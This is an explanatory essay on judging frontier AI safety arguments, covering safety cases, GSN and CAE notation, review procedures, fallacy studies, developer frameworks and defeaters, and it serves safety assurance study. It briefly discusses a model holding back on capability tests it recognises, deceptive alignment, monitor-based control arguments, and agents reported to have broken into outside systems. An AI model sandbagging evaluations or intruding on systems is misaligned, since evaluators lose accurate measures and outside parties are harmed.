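# Standards for judging AI safety arguments: formal safety cases and open critical review

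## What a safety argument is, and two standards for judging it

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written such arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft. Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, now write them too, usually before deciding whether to continue training a model or let people use it. Whoever writes the argument usually wants to go ahead, so someone else has to judge whether it is good. There is no agreement on how to do that.

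Readers can judge a safety argument by two standards. The first is whether it follows explicit rules about its structure, logic and evidence. The second is whether it has survived criticism from people who were free and able to attack it. Some proposals combine the two standards, but an argument can meet either one without meeting the other.

### Claim, evidence and the reasoning between them

Buhl, Hilton and colleagues write in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* that a developer needs three things to show that an AI system is safe: a precise claim about what "safe" means, some evidence, and an argument that links the two. In an invented example, a company wants to give its engineers a new model to help them write code. It claims that this model, used as an internal coding assistant, cannot enable a novice to carry out a serious cyberattack. Its evidence is a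 test in which 300 attempts at such an attack with the model's help all failed.

The claim is partly precise. "Used as an internal coding assistant" specifies the setting, and "novice" excludes the expert who might need only a little help, but "serious" is vague. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the objective of such a claim, which is the level of safety the developer says it has reached, from its scope, which is the set of conditions under which the argument holds. In the paper's illustrative objective, a risk is unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more, per year, of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The illustrative scope covers the model's design and training, who can get access to it and what safeguards are in place. It also allows for a certain amount of later improvement in the model. Once the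 model has improved by that much, the developer must write a new argument.

The evidence is only a fact about a test, and the company wants to reach a conclusion about use. Most of the difficulty lies in getting from one to the other. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out the usual steps for what they call an inability argument, one which holds that a system is simply not capable of causing the harm. Fitted to the coding assistant, their steps come to six premises:

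1. A red team, that is, a group whose job is to attack the system, has identified the ways in which a novice could use the model for a serious attack.
2. The red team has designed proxy tasks, chosen so that a model which cannot do the tasks cannot help with the real attacks either.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after testers fine-tune it (train it further) to do them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability to do the tasks if the model has it.
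5. The model will stay incapable for as long as the company uses it, even if it learns or the company modifies it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding strategies, compared with real users and with the AI system itself.

The 300 failures are direct evidence only for the third premise, and only for a weaker version of it if the testers never fine-tuned the model. Each of the other five premises needs its own support. Clymer and colleagues expect the last to be hard to defend because no red team will think of everything. Users might, for instance, find better ways than the testers did to connect the model to "scaffolding", extra software that lets it plan and use tools. A critic can therefore accept the figure of 300 and still reject the claim, because the tasks may have been too unlike a real attack, the model may have underperformed because it recognised the test, or somebody may later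 build better scaffolding.

The word "cannot" is also ambiguous. A pure inability argument holds in any realistic setting, including one where the model runs on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. If the company is actually confident because only its engineers have access, or because a monitor blocks suspicious requests, it is making what Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The safeguards are then among the premises, and 300 failures with them switched on are weak evidence about the model without them. Clymer and colleagues also describe two other families of argument. In a trustworthiness argument, the company accepts that the system could do the harm but claims that it will not, because it behaves reliably as intended. In a deference argument, the company relies on assurances from AI advisers whose judgment is at least as credible as that of human decision-makers.

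### Safety cases, risk reports and the two standards

A safety case uses evidence and an explicitly structured argument to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The definition comes from the UK Ministry of Defence, whose Defence Standard 00-56 also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid". According to Buhl, Sett and colleagues, a safety case is distinctive because it argues about outcomes. Neither a checklist showing that the developer followed good practice nor a folder of relevant test results qualifies. Even if the company in the example proved that it ran its 300 attempts by the best methods available, it would still have to explain why this shows that the coding assistant is safe enough. The author also bears the burden of proof, since everyone is to treat the system as unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

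A safety case concerns one system, whereas a safety framework is a developer's general policy for all its frontier models. The framework sets out which dangerous abilities to test for, what level of ability is cause for concern, and what to do when a model reaches it. A developer can base a safety case on its framework, for example by arguing that the model stays below every threshold in it, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must then also justify the thresholds.

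A risk report gathers the evidence for and against risk from a developer's systems, and its author does not have to conclude that they are safe. A risk report on the coding assistant would include the 300 failures. It might add that a few attempts came close, or that nobody tried a particular kind of scaffolding. It could end with an estimate of the risk that some readers would find too high.

The first of the two standards for judging both documents is a formal canon, an explicit set of rules of structure, validity and evidence that a safety argument must meet. The rules need not involve symbolic logic, but they often come with a diagram notation. The best-known notations are Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A reviewer using a formal canon could send the coding-assistant argument back because its fourth premise has no support, without having any opinion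 on whether the model is dangerous.

Open critical review means judging an argument by letting people who did not write it criticize it, and publishing both the criticism and the replies. For example, a critic might build better scaffolding, get the model through a task it had failed in the company's tests, and publish the result. The company would then have to reply publicly. "External review" is a broader term for any review by people outside the developer, published or not. An outside auditor who gives the board a confidential memo has done an external review, but nobody else can check the auditor's reasoning or the company's response.

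### Three separate choices

Disputes about safety cases tend to mix several questions. One is how strictly the argument must follow a set structure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) promotes safety cases but is unsure about this. When it announced its research programme in 2024, it listed the right amount of structure as an open question and said that most of the crucial details would depend on scientific debate about experiments, however people laid out the argument.

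Safety documents also differ in whether the author must argue that the system is safe or report the evidence for and against. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer argue only for safety and a third party write an opposing "risk case", so that evaluators hear both sides, roughly as a court does. In a risk report, one author presents both sides.

The remaining choice is who may examine the argument. Buhl and colleagues at AISI describe the simplest arrangement. A writer sends the safety case to a red team, which either returns it with objections or passes it to a decision-maker, who approves or rejects it. All of this can happen inside one company, and they think safety cases are currently most useful for internal decisions. They can imagine developers later sharing safety cases with third parties and publishing them in some form.

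Nothing forces these choices to go together, as a few combinations show.

| Form | Author's task | Who may examine it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured | Argue for safety | Anyone | A published safety case open to all critics |
| Structured | Argue for safety | Reviewers and managers inside the company | A safety case that an internal red team checks before a launch decision |
| Structured | Report both sides | The public, with redactions; chosen outsiders see more | A risk report with numbered claims |
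| Free prose | Argue for safety | Anyone | A launch announcement explaining why the company thinks its model is safe |
| Free prose | Report both sides | Staff only | An unstructured report seen only inside the company |

Separating these choices makes it easier to see which one an objection applies to. The alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their "epistemic effects", and holds that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. This criticism concerns the author's task. A developer could accept it, report the evidence on both sides, and still publish every step of the argument in GSN. Similarly, objecting to secrecy does not by itself give a reason to prefer free prose to a diagram.

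### From nuclear regulation to frontier AI

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the safety case entered British nuclear regulation in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following specific design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics said that a company could comply with every rule without thinking through the safety of its plant as a whole. The safety case made the company responsible for that work, requiring it to explain in its own way why its system was safe enough. The method spread to defence, aerospace, autonomous vehicles, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

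Safety cases are popular, but their effectiveness is less settled. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, who recommend them for AI, report that practitioners mostly consider them effective but that there is little empirical evidence either way. They also report the main criticism from within engineering, that good safety cases are hard to write and review, and poor ones give false assurance.

Interest in safety cases within AI dates from 2024. Clymer and colleagues published their framework that March. AISI, then still called the AI Safety Institute, made safety cases a research programme and began to collaborate with two frontier developers and with research groups including Apollo Research and Redwood Research. It acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It proposed to start with "sketches", which set out what the argument and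 evidence would look like if certain experiments came out well. Buhl, Sett and colleagues, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then argued for using safety cases in company decisions and in regulation.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, think that AI researchers adopted the name "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start the design and maintain it until the system is taken out of service. The AI versions mostly concentrate on the moment of deployment and argue that the finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. Feakins and colleagues write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only one part of the argument. The evidence for the coding assistant, for example, consists of 300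 tests on a finished model. It doesn't cover the training data or whether anyone considered leaving out material on hacking. The criticism is fair to the literature of 2024, but it has less force against the plans OpenAI announced in 2026, which start at the training stage.

### What developers now promise

By early 2026, twelve companies had some kind of safety framework. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 companies that followed. The frameworks differ a good deal in the kind of argument they call for.

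Google DeepMind used the term "safety case" early. Its framework, as AISI quoted it in 2024, defined the second level of deployment safeguards as "safety case with red team validation", meaning a document that argues for safety and an attack on it. The company still handles approval internally. Under the 2025 wording reproduced in *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), when a model reaches an alert threshold, the response plan goes to corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council for review and approval.

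Anthropic began with a similar approach, "affirmative cases" for its more dangerous future models, and has since moved to reporting. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, has a chapter on Risk Reports, with rules on their contents, redactions and external review. In its announcement, extracts of which appear on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic promises to publish a report online every three to six months, "with some redactions". It also promises that outside reviewers will see all or nearly all of the text and review the company's reasoning in public. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with a say over the company's board, the power to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, keeps the chapter.

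A Risk Report can be tightly structured. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), the chapter on misalignment (models acting on goals that their developers did not intend) has a "core argument" with eight numbered claims. The third, that severe and pervasive misalignment unnoticed by Anthropic is very unlikely, has four subclaims. All eight claims point towards low or manageable risk. A section on limitations and an overall assessment follow. The chapter is close to a safety case in form, and arguably in spirit too.

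The larger change in version 3 is that a reader who finds a Risk Report unconvincing can no longer point to a promise that Anthropic will stop on its own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists the critic Nathan Calvin's complaints, one of which is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. GovAI is more forgiving. It prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company would break in practice, and leaves open whether the change will do good on balance.

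OpenAI has moved in the other direction. On 28 September 2026, after a summer in which its agents had broken into outside systems, the company published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues (reinforcement learning is the stage at which a model learns by trial and reward). Ideally, this documentation would rise to the level of a safety case, but OpenAI did not make that a requirement and called safety cases an "aspirational north star".

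The procedure includes critics, though all of them are insiders. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an account in Chinese, that another team member must look for flaws in the safety documentation, assess the risk independently, and write a dissent. The training team must answer it. The file then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check that the argument is sound. Mowshowitz, who follows the industry closely, welcomed the list in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that carrying out every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

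The guidelines also cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted, so the decision to hand a finished coding assistant to the company's engineers would fall outside them. OpenAI closed part of this gap on 18 November. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal deployment and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI did not say that each review depends on a full safety case.

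Since then both companies have asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a law that would make developers assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block the training or use if they found the risk unacceptable. OpenAI proposed a shared series of capability thresholds, at each of which labs would be required to show that they have adequate safeguards. The AI-assisted digest *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open where the first threshold lies and what a lab would have to show to pass it.

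## The formal canon: structure, validity and evidence

A reviewer needs to see the parts of a safety argument before judging it by explicit rules. Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Most rules in a formal canon concern what the tree may contain and how each level must relate to the next.

### CAE, GSN and Toulmin

CAE has three kinds of element. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the model cannot do the test tasks". Evidence is a document or a result, such as the log of the tests. An argument, in CAE, is only the step between two levels, which explains how the lower claims or the evidence establish the claim above. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the Assurance 2.0 method, also want each step to have a side-warrant that explains why the lower claims are enough. Authors who follow them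 build the steps from a small set of templates called CAE Blocks. One template, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. Another, substitution, replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as replacing a claim about real attacks with a claim about proxy tasks.

GSN has more elements and different names for them. A claim is a "goal", a "strategy" explains how the author divides a goal into smaller ones, and a "solution" refers to data or results that serve as evidence. Feakins and colleagues point out that a solution is not itself a claim. Context, assumptions and justifications sit at the side of the tree, but they can matter a lot. The safety researcher Graydon quotes an example in which the author argues over "all hazards", a phrase with no definite meaning until a context element points to the list of hazards the author means. GSN is widely used in some industries.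 Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

Both notations draw partly on the work of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that textbook logic is a poor model of how people justify claims in practice. In Toulmin's model, a person supports a claim with grounds, and a warrant is the general rule that justifies the step from grounds to claim. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim, and a rebuttal is a condition under which the step fails. For the coding assistant, the grounds are the 300 failed attempts, the warrant is that a model that fails a good test will also fail in real use, and one rebuttal is "unless the model was holding back".

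Graydon notes in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) that definitions of GSN refer to Toulmin but do not define the notation in his terms. As a result, an author can connect several goals directly to the goal above them, with no strategy or justification, and still have a correct GSN diagram. The argument then lacks a warrant, and the diagram does not show that it is missing.

### The coding assistant as a tree

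Suppose the company with the coding assistant draws its argument for the first time. It might produce this:

- C0, the top-level claim: used as an internal coding assistant, the model cannot enable a novice to carry out a serious cyberattack.
  - C1: the red team has identified the ways in which a novice could use the model for such an attack.
  - C2: a model that cannot do the proxy tasks cannot help with any of those attacks.
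  - C3: the model cannot do the proxy tasks.
    - Evidence for C3: a log of 300 attempts, all of which failed.

The tree looks complete, since every claim has something below it or still needs its own evidence. But the company still has to write the side-warrant for the lowest step, and the only one that would justify that step is "if a model fails 300 attempts at the tasks, it cannot do them". Writing this down makes it easy to see that it is false, since a model that has the ability may still underperform.

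To repair the side-warrant, the company has to add a condition, and the condition turns out to be a missing subclaim. The bottom of the tree now reads:

- C3: the model cannot do the proxy tasks.
  - C3.1: the model failed all 300 attempts. Evidence: the log.
  - C3.2: the attempts drew out the model's full ability. Evidence: none so far.
  - Side-warrant: a model that fails attempts which draw out its full ability cannot do the tasks.

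In ordinary prose, it is easy to miss the gap between what a model did and what it can do. A report might read "in 300 attempts the model was unable to complete the tasks", where "unable" implies that the model can't complete them, although the attempts show only that it didn't.

Checking the side-warrant at the top of the tree reveals another missing claim. C1, C2 and C3 describe the model on the day of the tests, but C0 covers the whole time the engineers use it. The company therefore also needs a claim that nobody will fine-tune the model or build software around it that makes it more capable. Both missing claims are on Clymer and colleagues' list for inability arguments, so an experienced author might have included them anyway. But a reviewer who had never seen the list could find them by asking, at each step, whether the lower claims could all be true and the upper one false.

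### Four tests

That question is a test of logical validity. In the definition of Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, an argument is logically valid if its reasoning steps hold in every interpretation, whatever the terms in them mean. In symbols, the repaired step has the form

(C3.1 ∧ C3.2) → C3, C3.1, C3.2 ⊢ C3

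where the conditional is the side-warrant. Any step of this form is valid, including a silly one. If the side-warrant were "if the office is in London and the log is long, the model is safe", the conclusion would still follow from the premises. Validity is therefore cheap once the author has written a side-warrant, and most of the work is in showing that the side-warrant is true.

Barrett and colleagues call an argument sound if it is valid and all its steps are so well justified that people can accept them as true. Logic textbooks are stricter and require the premises to be true. Assessors can check whether a premise is true only by examining its justification, so the assurance definition requires as much as anyone can show. An argument can meet that definition and still be wrong.

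The sufficiency of the evidence is a separate question, which arises at the lowest level of the tree. The evidence has to fit the claim better than it fits the alternatives. Users of Assurance 2.0 weigh evidence with confirmation theory, a branch of philosophy that compares how likely a result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. The 300 failures are what one would expect whether the model lacks the ability or has it and hides it, so they are almost no evidence against hidden ability.

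Bloomfield and Rushby also require indefeasibility, an idea from the theory of knowledge, which means that no credible doubt may remain that could change the conclusion. An assessor can test validity by reading the written argument, but indefeasibility also depends on what the argument leaves out. The company could have a valid argument with good support for every claim and still fail this requirement because nobody had asked whether a novice might combine the assistant with a second, less restricted model. The author has to search for such doubts, which the literature calls defeaters, and deal with each one. Nobody can list every possible doubt, so people have to judge which doubts are credible and when the search has gone far enough, and the rules offer limited guidance on this.

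### Deductive and inductive steps

A step is deductive if the truth of the lower claims guarantees the truth of the upper one, and inductive if it only makes the upper one likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want authors to make steps deductive wherever they can, and to mark and justify any remaining gap. In an inductive step, the doubt is about whether the premises are enough to establish the conclusion, and no box in the diagram represents that doubt. If the author closes the gap with another premise, as happened with C3.2, the doubt is then about that premise, and a reviewer can ask what supports it.

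Graydon is less impressed, and gives an example of reasoning found in most safety arguments: the engineers identified hazards adequately and manage each identified hazard acceptably, so they manage all hazards acceptably. This step is inductive, because an accident from an unidentified hazard would refute the conclusion. An author could make it deductive by changing the first premise to "all hazards have been identified", but Graydon thinks this would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

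Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that the deductive version is meant to move the doubt about unidentified hazards into a sentence that a critic can deny, even though the risk from those hazards stays the same. But no careful engineer would want to sign a sentence that says "we found everything", because records of the search can only support "we searched adequately". A rule that favours deductive steps may therefore push authors to overclaim or, as Graydon warns, simply to assert a generalisation as if it were a rule of logic. Authors of inductive arguments can avoid this by saying "probably", but they then have to say how probable. Graydon reports that researchers have proposed many ways of doing so, none known to be adequate in all cases.

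Both sides accept the use of induction. Rushby accepts that safety cases contain elements that are not simple logical deductions, such as probabilities, appeals to expert judgement, and lists of hazards that may be incomplete. Inferring a model's ability from a test log is always inductive. For example, a model that succeeds on average once in every hundred independent attempts still has about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all of 300 attempts.

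One research group that Graydon surveyed, led by Charles Haley, split arguments about security requirements into two parts. An outer argument in symbolic logic derived the requirement from premises about the system, and inner arguments in an extended form of Toulmin's model supported each premise. In their example, one premise of the proof is that anyone with personnel-department credentials belongs to the personnel department. The inner argument supports this premise on the grounds that honest administrators hand the credentials over in person, and it includes a dishonest employee as a rebuttal. Some of the group's industrial partners saw no use for the outer proof and wanted to go straight to the inner arguments.

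### Kelly's review procedure

Rules about structure are of little use unless reviewers apply them in some order. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose doctoral thesis set out a method for building GSN arguments, proposed a staged procedure in 2007. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) includes it in its guidance. It has four stages:

1. Comprehension. The reviewer works out what the claims and evidence are and how the author connects them. If the argument is in prose, this may mean drawing the tree.
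2. Well-formedness. The reviewer looks for structural errors, such as circular support or a claim with nothing underneath.
3. Expressive sufficiency. The reviewer asks whether the author has said enough for a reader to judge the argument, with terms defined and context given.
4. Criticism and defeat. The reviewer asks whether the premises really establish the conclusion, and looks for counter-evidence.

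With the coding assistant, a reviewer would notice at the second stage that C3.2 has no evidence, and at the third would ask for "serious" to be defined. The reviewer would ask whether a cleverer red team could have made the model succeed only at the fourth stage. This order saves effort because reviewers don't look for counter-evidence to a claim until its meaning is clear. But a hurried reviewer can complete the first three stages and produce a substantial list of corrections without ever asking whether the system is dangerous.

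### Fallacies in real safety arguments

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for faulty reasoning in real safety arguments. They found eight that were publicly available and chose three that people without expert knowledge of the industry could follow. Two concerned European air traffic: a plan to let aircraft fly with less vertical distance between them, and a study for a safety case covering the whole airspace. The third concerned a store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. Two of the researchers read each argument independently, marked faulty reasoning, and then agreed on a combined list.

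| Safety case | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of bulleted prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault, with 16 instances, was using the wrong reasons, meaning premises that don't bear on the claim they are supposed to support. In the vertical-separation case, four premises supported the claim that there was enough direct evidence that the flight crews' training design was valid. Three of them were only claims that somebody had specified various parts of the training, which doesn't help in deciding whether the design is good. In the whole-airspace case, both reviewers objected to inferring the safety of the whole from the safety of each region without considering what happens when one controller hands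 an aircraft to another.

Greenwell and colleagues based their conclusion that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments on only three cases, which were chosen for readability. Both air-traffic documents were preliminary, and the reviewers were researchers testing their own hypothesis. They judged the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so the study cannot show whether any of the 45 fallacies concealed a real danger.

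The two arguments written in GSN contained 43 of the 45 bad steps, and both reviewers found the one written in prose the most convincing. The arguments had different authors, subjects and stages of work, so this is not a fair comparison between notations. The higher count may even favour GSN, if a diagram makes bad steps easier to spot. But it does show that drawing an argument as a tree does not prevent them.

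### The case for a canon

People who favour explicit rules rely on roughly three premises. One is that writing out the steps of an argument exposes hidden assumptions. Rushby notes that guidelines and standards essentially specify only what evidence to produce. Buhl and colleagues expect an explicit argument to help both developers and outsiders find shortcomings in a risk assessment. Barrett and colleagues give an example from a trial with a fictional robotics company. The team adopted an existing argument with a side-warrant that treated oversight of AI agents as equivalent to oversight of human employees. They found no evidence for this equivalence, and AI agents differ from people in how fast they work and how much they produce. The team therefore withdrew the side-warrant and designed stricter controls.

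The objection is that authors can only write down the assumptions they notice. Nobody would see that C3.2 was missing without first considering that a model might hide its ability. A neat argument tree may even discourage people from looking for missing assumptions, because it looks finished.

Another premise is that structure lets people locate their disagreement. A manager and a critic who disagree about whether the coding assistant is safe may find that they agree on everything except C3.2, and can then design an experiment to settle it. Without the tree, they might argue about the conclusion for weeks. But Greenwell's two reviewers overlapped, by subtraction, on only 4 of the 29 fallacies flagged in the vertical-separation case and 4 of the 14 in the whole-airspace case. Part of the difference is trivial, since reviewer A stopped marking one bad inference after its first few appearances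 and reviewer B marked every one. However, each reviewer also found two ambiguous passages in the vertical-separation case, and none of them matched. Labelled steps make it easier to say where one disagrees, but each reader may still disagree in several places.

The remaining premise is that reviewers can check for omissions. To help them do so, Greenwell and colleagues listed 33 fallacies in eight categories. One is arguing from ignorance, which means supporting a claim by pointing out that nobody has evidence against it. The argument for the coding assistant is uncomfortably close to this, because it relies on a failure to find a successful attack. By the list's definition, such an argument is not a fallacy if the search was exhaustive enough, so a reviewer using the list would ask how exhaustive the search was.

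However, judging whether an argument is exhaustive enough requires knowledge of cyberattacks and language models, which no list of fallacies contains. Greenwell and colleagues also assumed that safety arguments contain no deliberate deception and left out wishful thinking because no author would state it openly. But a strong wish to launch may still influence which branches an author draws.

Together, the premises reasonably support the claim that a canon makes flaws easier to find for someone who knows the subject and is willing to look. They don't establish that a canon leads to safer systems, and there is still little empirical evidence on whether it does.

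### What symbolic logic would add

Having a computer check the steps of an argument is one way to catch errors that people miss. Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016) observe in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* that reviewing is manual work that needs expensive expertise. Rushby has proposed translating as much of a safety case as possible into symbolic logic and running it through a proof checker, which would leave human reviewers to assess the parts that need judgement. A reviewer could also delete an assumption and see where the proof fails.

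Graydon looked for evidence supporting this kind of proposal by searching four digital libraries and selecting 20 papers that suggested making assurance arguments formal in some way. Some proposed strict rules about which elements of a diagram may connect to which. Others proposed replacing ordinary language with symbols, or inductive steps with deductive ones. Six papers claimed or implied that mechanical checking would justify more confidence in the conclusion. None of the 20 had substantial evidence of a benefit, or even of a problem for formal logic to solve. Graydon credits only Rushby with saying candidly that the benefit is a hypothesis that needs experimental testing.

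Graydon's main argument relies on the difference between formal and informal fallacies. A formal fallacy is a flaw in the pattern of an argument, which a reader could detect even if every term were a meaningless symbol. An informal fallacy depends on meaning. Graydon uses a fictional Desert Bank to show how software misses informal fallacies. Desert Bank is a bank, banks are adjacent to rivers, and so Desert Bank is adjacent to a river. Software accepts this proof because it cannot detect that "bank" has changed meaning. It would also accept a proof about the coding assistant in which "serious" meant one thing in the red team's plan and another in the top-level claim.

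Graydon then re-examined the fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found and concluded that none of the seven kinds was strictly formal. A proof checker would not obviously have helped with any of them. An author who uses the wrong reasons in prose can assert the same bad inference as a symbolic rule, and the checker will apply it. Symbolic logic may also be unreadable to managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors, whom a safety case has to inform. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues (2019), who work on machine-checked cases, agree that assurance cases are mainly for human readers.

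These doubts apply to symbols and proof checkers, not to most of the canon. The company found the gap at C3.2 with an English sentence and some knowledge of how models fail tests. Graydon's survey is also more than ten years old, and he worked alone and read only English-language papers. He proposed experiments to measure whether formalisation helps reviewers find errors and how much it slows readers down.

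### Borrowing the name

Supporters of safety cases for AI often point to their record in older industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this record supports using them for AI only if the AI versions use the methods that produced it. If only the name carries over, they write, the reason for choosing safety cases disappears, and developers should use a different term for what they are doing.

Some of their examples concern the notation. In one, a published AI argument in CAE links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument in between to explain why the evidence is enough. The purpose of the notation is to supply that explanation. A reviewer at Kelly's second or third stage should have caught the omission.

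Their deeper criticism concerns the work that comes before the diagram. A safety engineer first defines the system and its setting, then identifies hazards (potential sources of harm) and the hazardous events that can lead to harm. The engineer estimates the probability and severity of each harm, tries to remove the hazard or reduce the risk, and records the remaining risk and who accepted it. The safety case documents this process. Without that work, the case can become what engineers call "paper safety", a document that confirms a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues find that much of the AI literature starts from a few catastrophic capabilities and gives no consistent account of what counts as a hazard. For example, they ask whether a model pursuing a badly specified goal is a hazard from the start or only once it could cause billions of dollars of damage.

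They offer an example in GSN. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and beneath it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. As a complete case it would be invalid, because there are other routes to catastrophe. They present it only as an illustration, but it suggests that following established practice will not settle which hazards to include. They say that this is still unclear for frontier AI, and that the field lacks the standards from which other industries derive their safety requirements.

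### A case that nobody understands

An argument might pass every check described so far and still fail to inform the decision-maker. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recall in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan highlighted the risk of safety cases becoming bureaucratic paperwork. Barrett and colleagues (August 2026) think this risk has grown. In the past, they say, a good safety case was sufficient evidence that its creators understood the system. Now developers work under time pressure, and AI tools can produce coherent claims, side-warrants and evidence summaries that no human has thought through.

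The proposal would make understanding something an auditor can assess. The engineers write an "Understanding Basis", which is a safety case in Assurance 2.0 form with some extra analyses. In one, they list the simplifications in the argument and ask whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. In another, they compare the case with what is known in neighbouring fields and explain any surprises. They also look for "pathological coherence", where an argument is coherent only because somebody has left out awkward facts or drawn the system's boundary too narrowly.

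The decision maker then writes a "Personal Understanding Statement", a small safety case with the top-level claim "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D". It must cover the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why that decision is preferred to the alternatives. For each of these, the decision maker should be able to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. Possible tests include retelling part of the diagram as a story, defending the case without AI help, and responding to plausible but flawed AI output. Decision makers who rely on someone else's understanding must say so and justify it. They also keep a register of what they do not understand and whether the decision depends on it.

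A team of four tested the method over twelve weeks, supported by a research lead and the method's developer. They played domain experts and decision makers at the fictional robotics company, which wanted to use an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for robots that work beside people. Through the analyses, the team found they could not make a case for the original plan, so they narrowed the use, added controls, and replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to pay for more development and evidence. They also sketched how the method would apply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

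Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they gathered no evidence for the new controls, so they could not assess how well it would support the claims, and that the case was too immature for an analysis of residual risk and confidence. Most importantly, they report that nobody took the tests they designed to check the decision maker's understanding. The trial therefore gives some reason to think that the extra analyses help engineers improve a plan, but no reason to think that an executive who passes the tests understands the system better, or makes better decisions, than one who fails. Writing the statements did force team members to admit that they still didn't understand parts of the case they had built. In a large company, the chief executive may rely on the head of technology, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how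 the chief executive could show that this reliance is justified.

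## Defeaters: recording what would overturn the argument

An author who searches for defeaters, the doubts that could overturn the conclusion, can record each one next to the part of the argument it threatens. A manager or auditor who reads the safety case later can then see what worried people and how they dealt with it. This makes criticism part of the formal approach, because the safety case contains objections as well as support. How much this helps depends on who looks for the objections and when they stop.

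### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

The term "defeater" comes from epistemology. The philosopher John Pollock studied defeasible reasoning, in which someone has a good reason for a belief but may have to give up the belief on learning more. He distinguished two kinds of defeater, and engineers have adopted the distinction, for example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, which may still be true. Suppose a visitor believes a wall is red because it looks red. If the owner mentions that she painted it white last week, her statement is a rebutting defeater. If the visitor instead notices that a red lamp lights the room, he has an undercutting defeater, because a white wall would also look red in that light.

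Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction*, add a third kind, the undermining defeater, which casts doubt on the evidence. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. Learning that Tweety is a penguin rebuts the conclusion, and learning that Tweety is a bat undermines the premise. Learning that Tweety is a young bird of a species that flies undercuts the step from premise to conclusion, because the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain.

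The argument for the coding assistant could face one of each:

- Rebutting: an engineer gets the model through a proxy task with new scaffolding, so C3, the claim that it cannot do the tasks, is false.
- Undermining: the log of 300 failures turns out to cover an earlier version of the model.
- Undercutting: the model recognised the tests and held back. The log is accurate, but the failures no longer show that the model lacks the ability.

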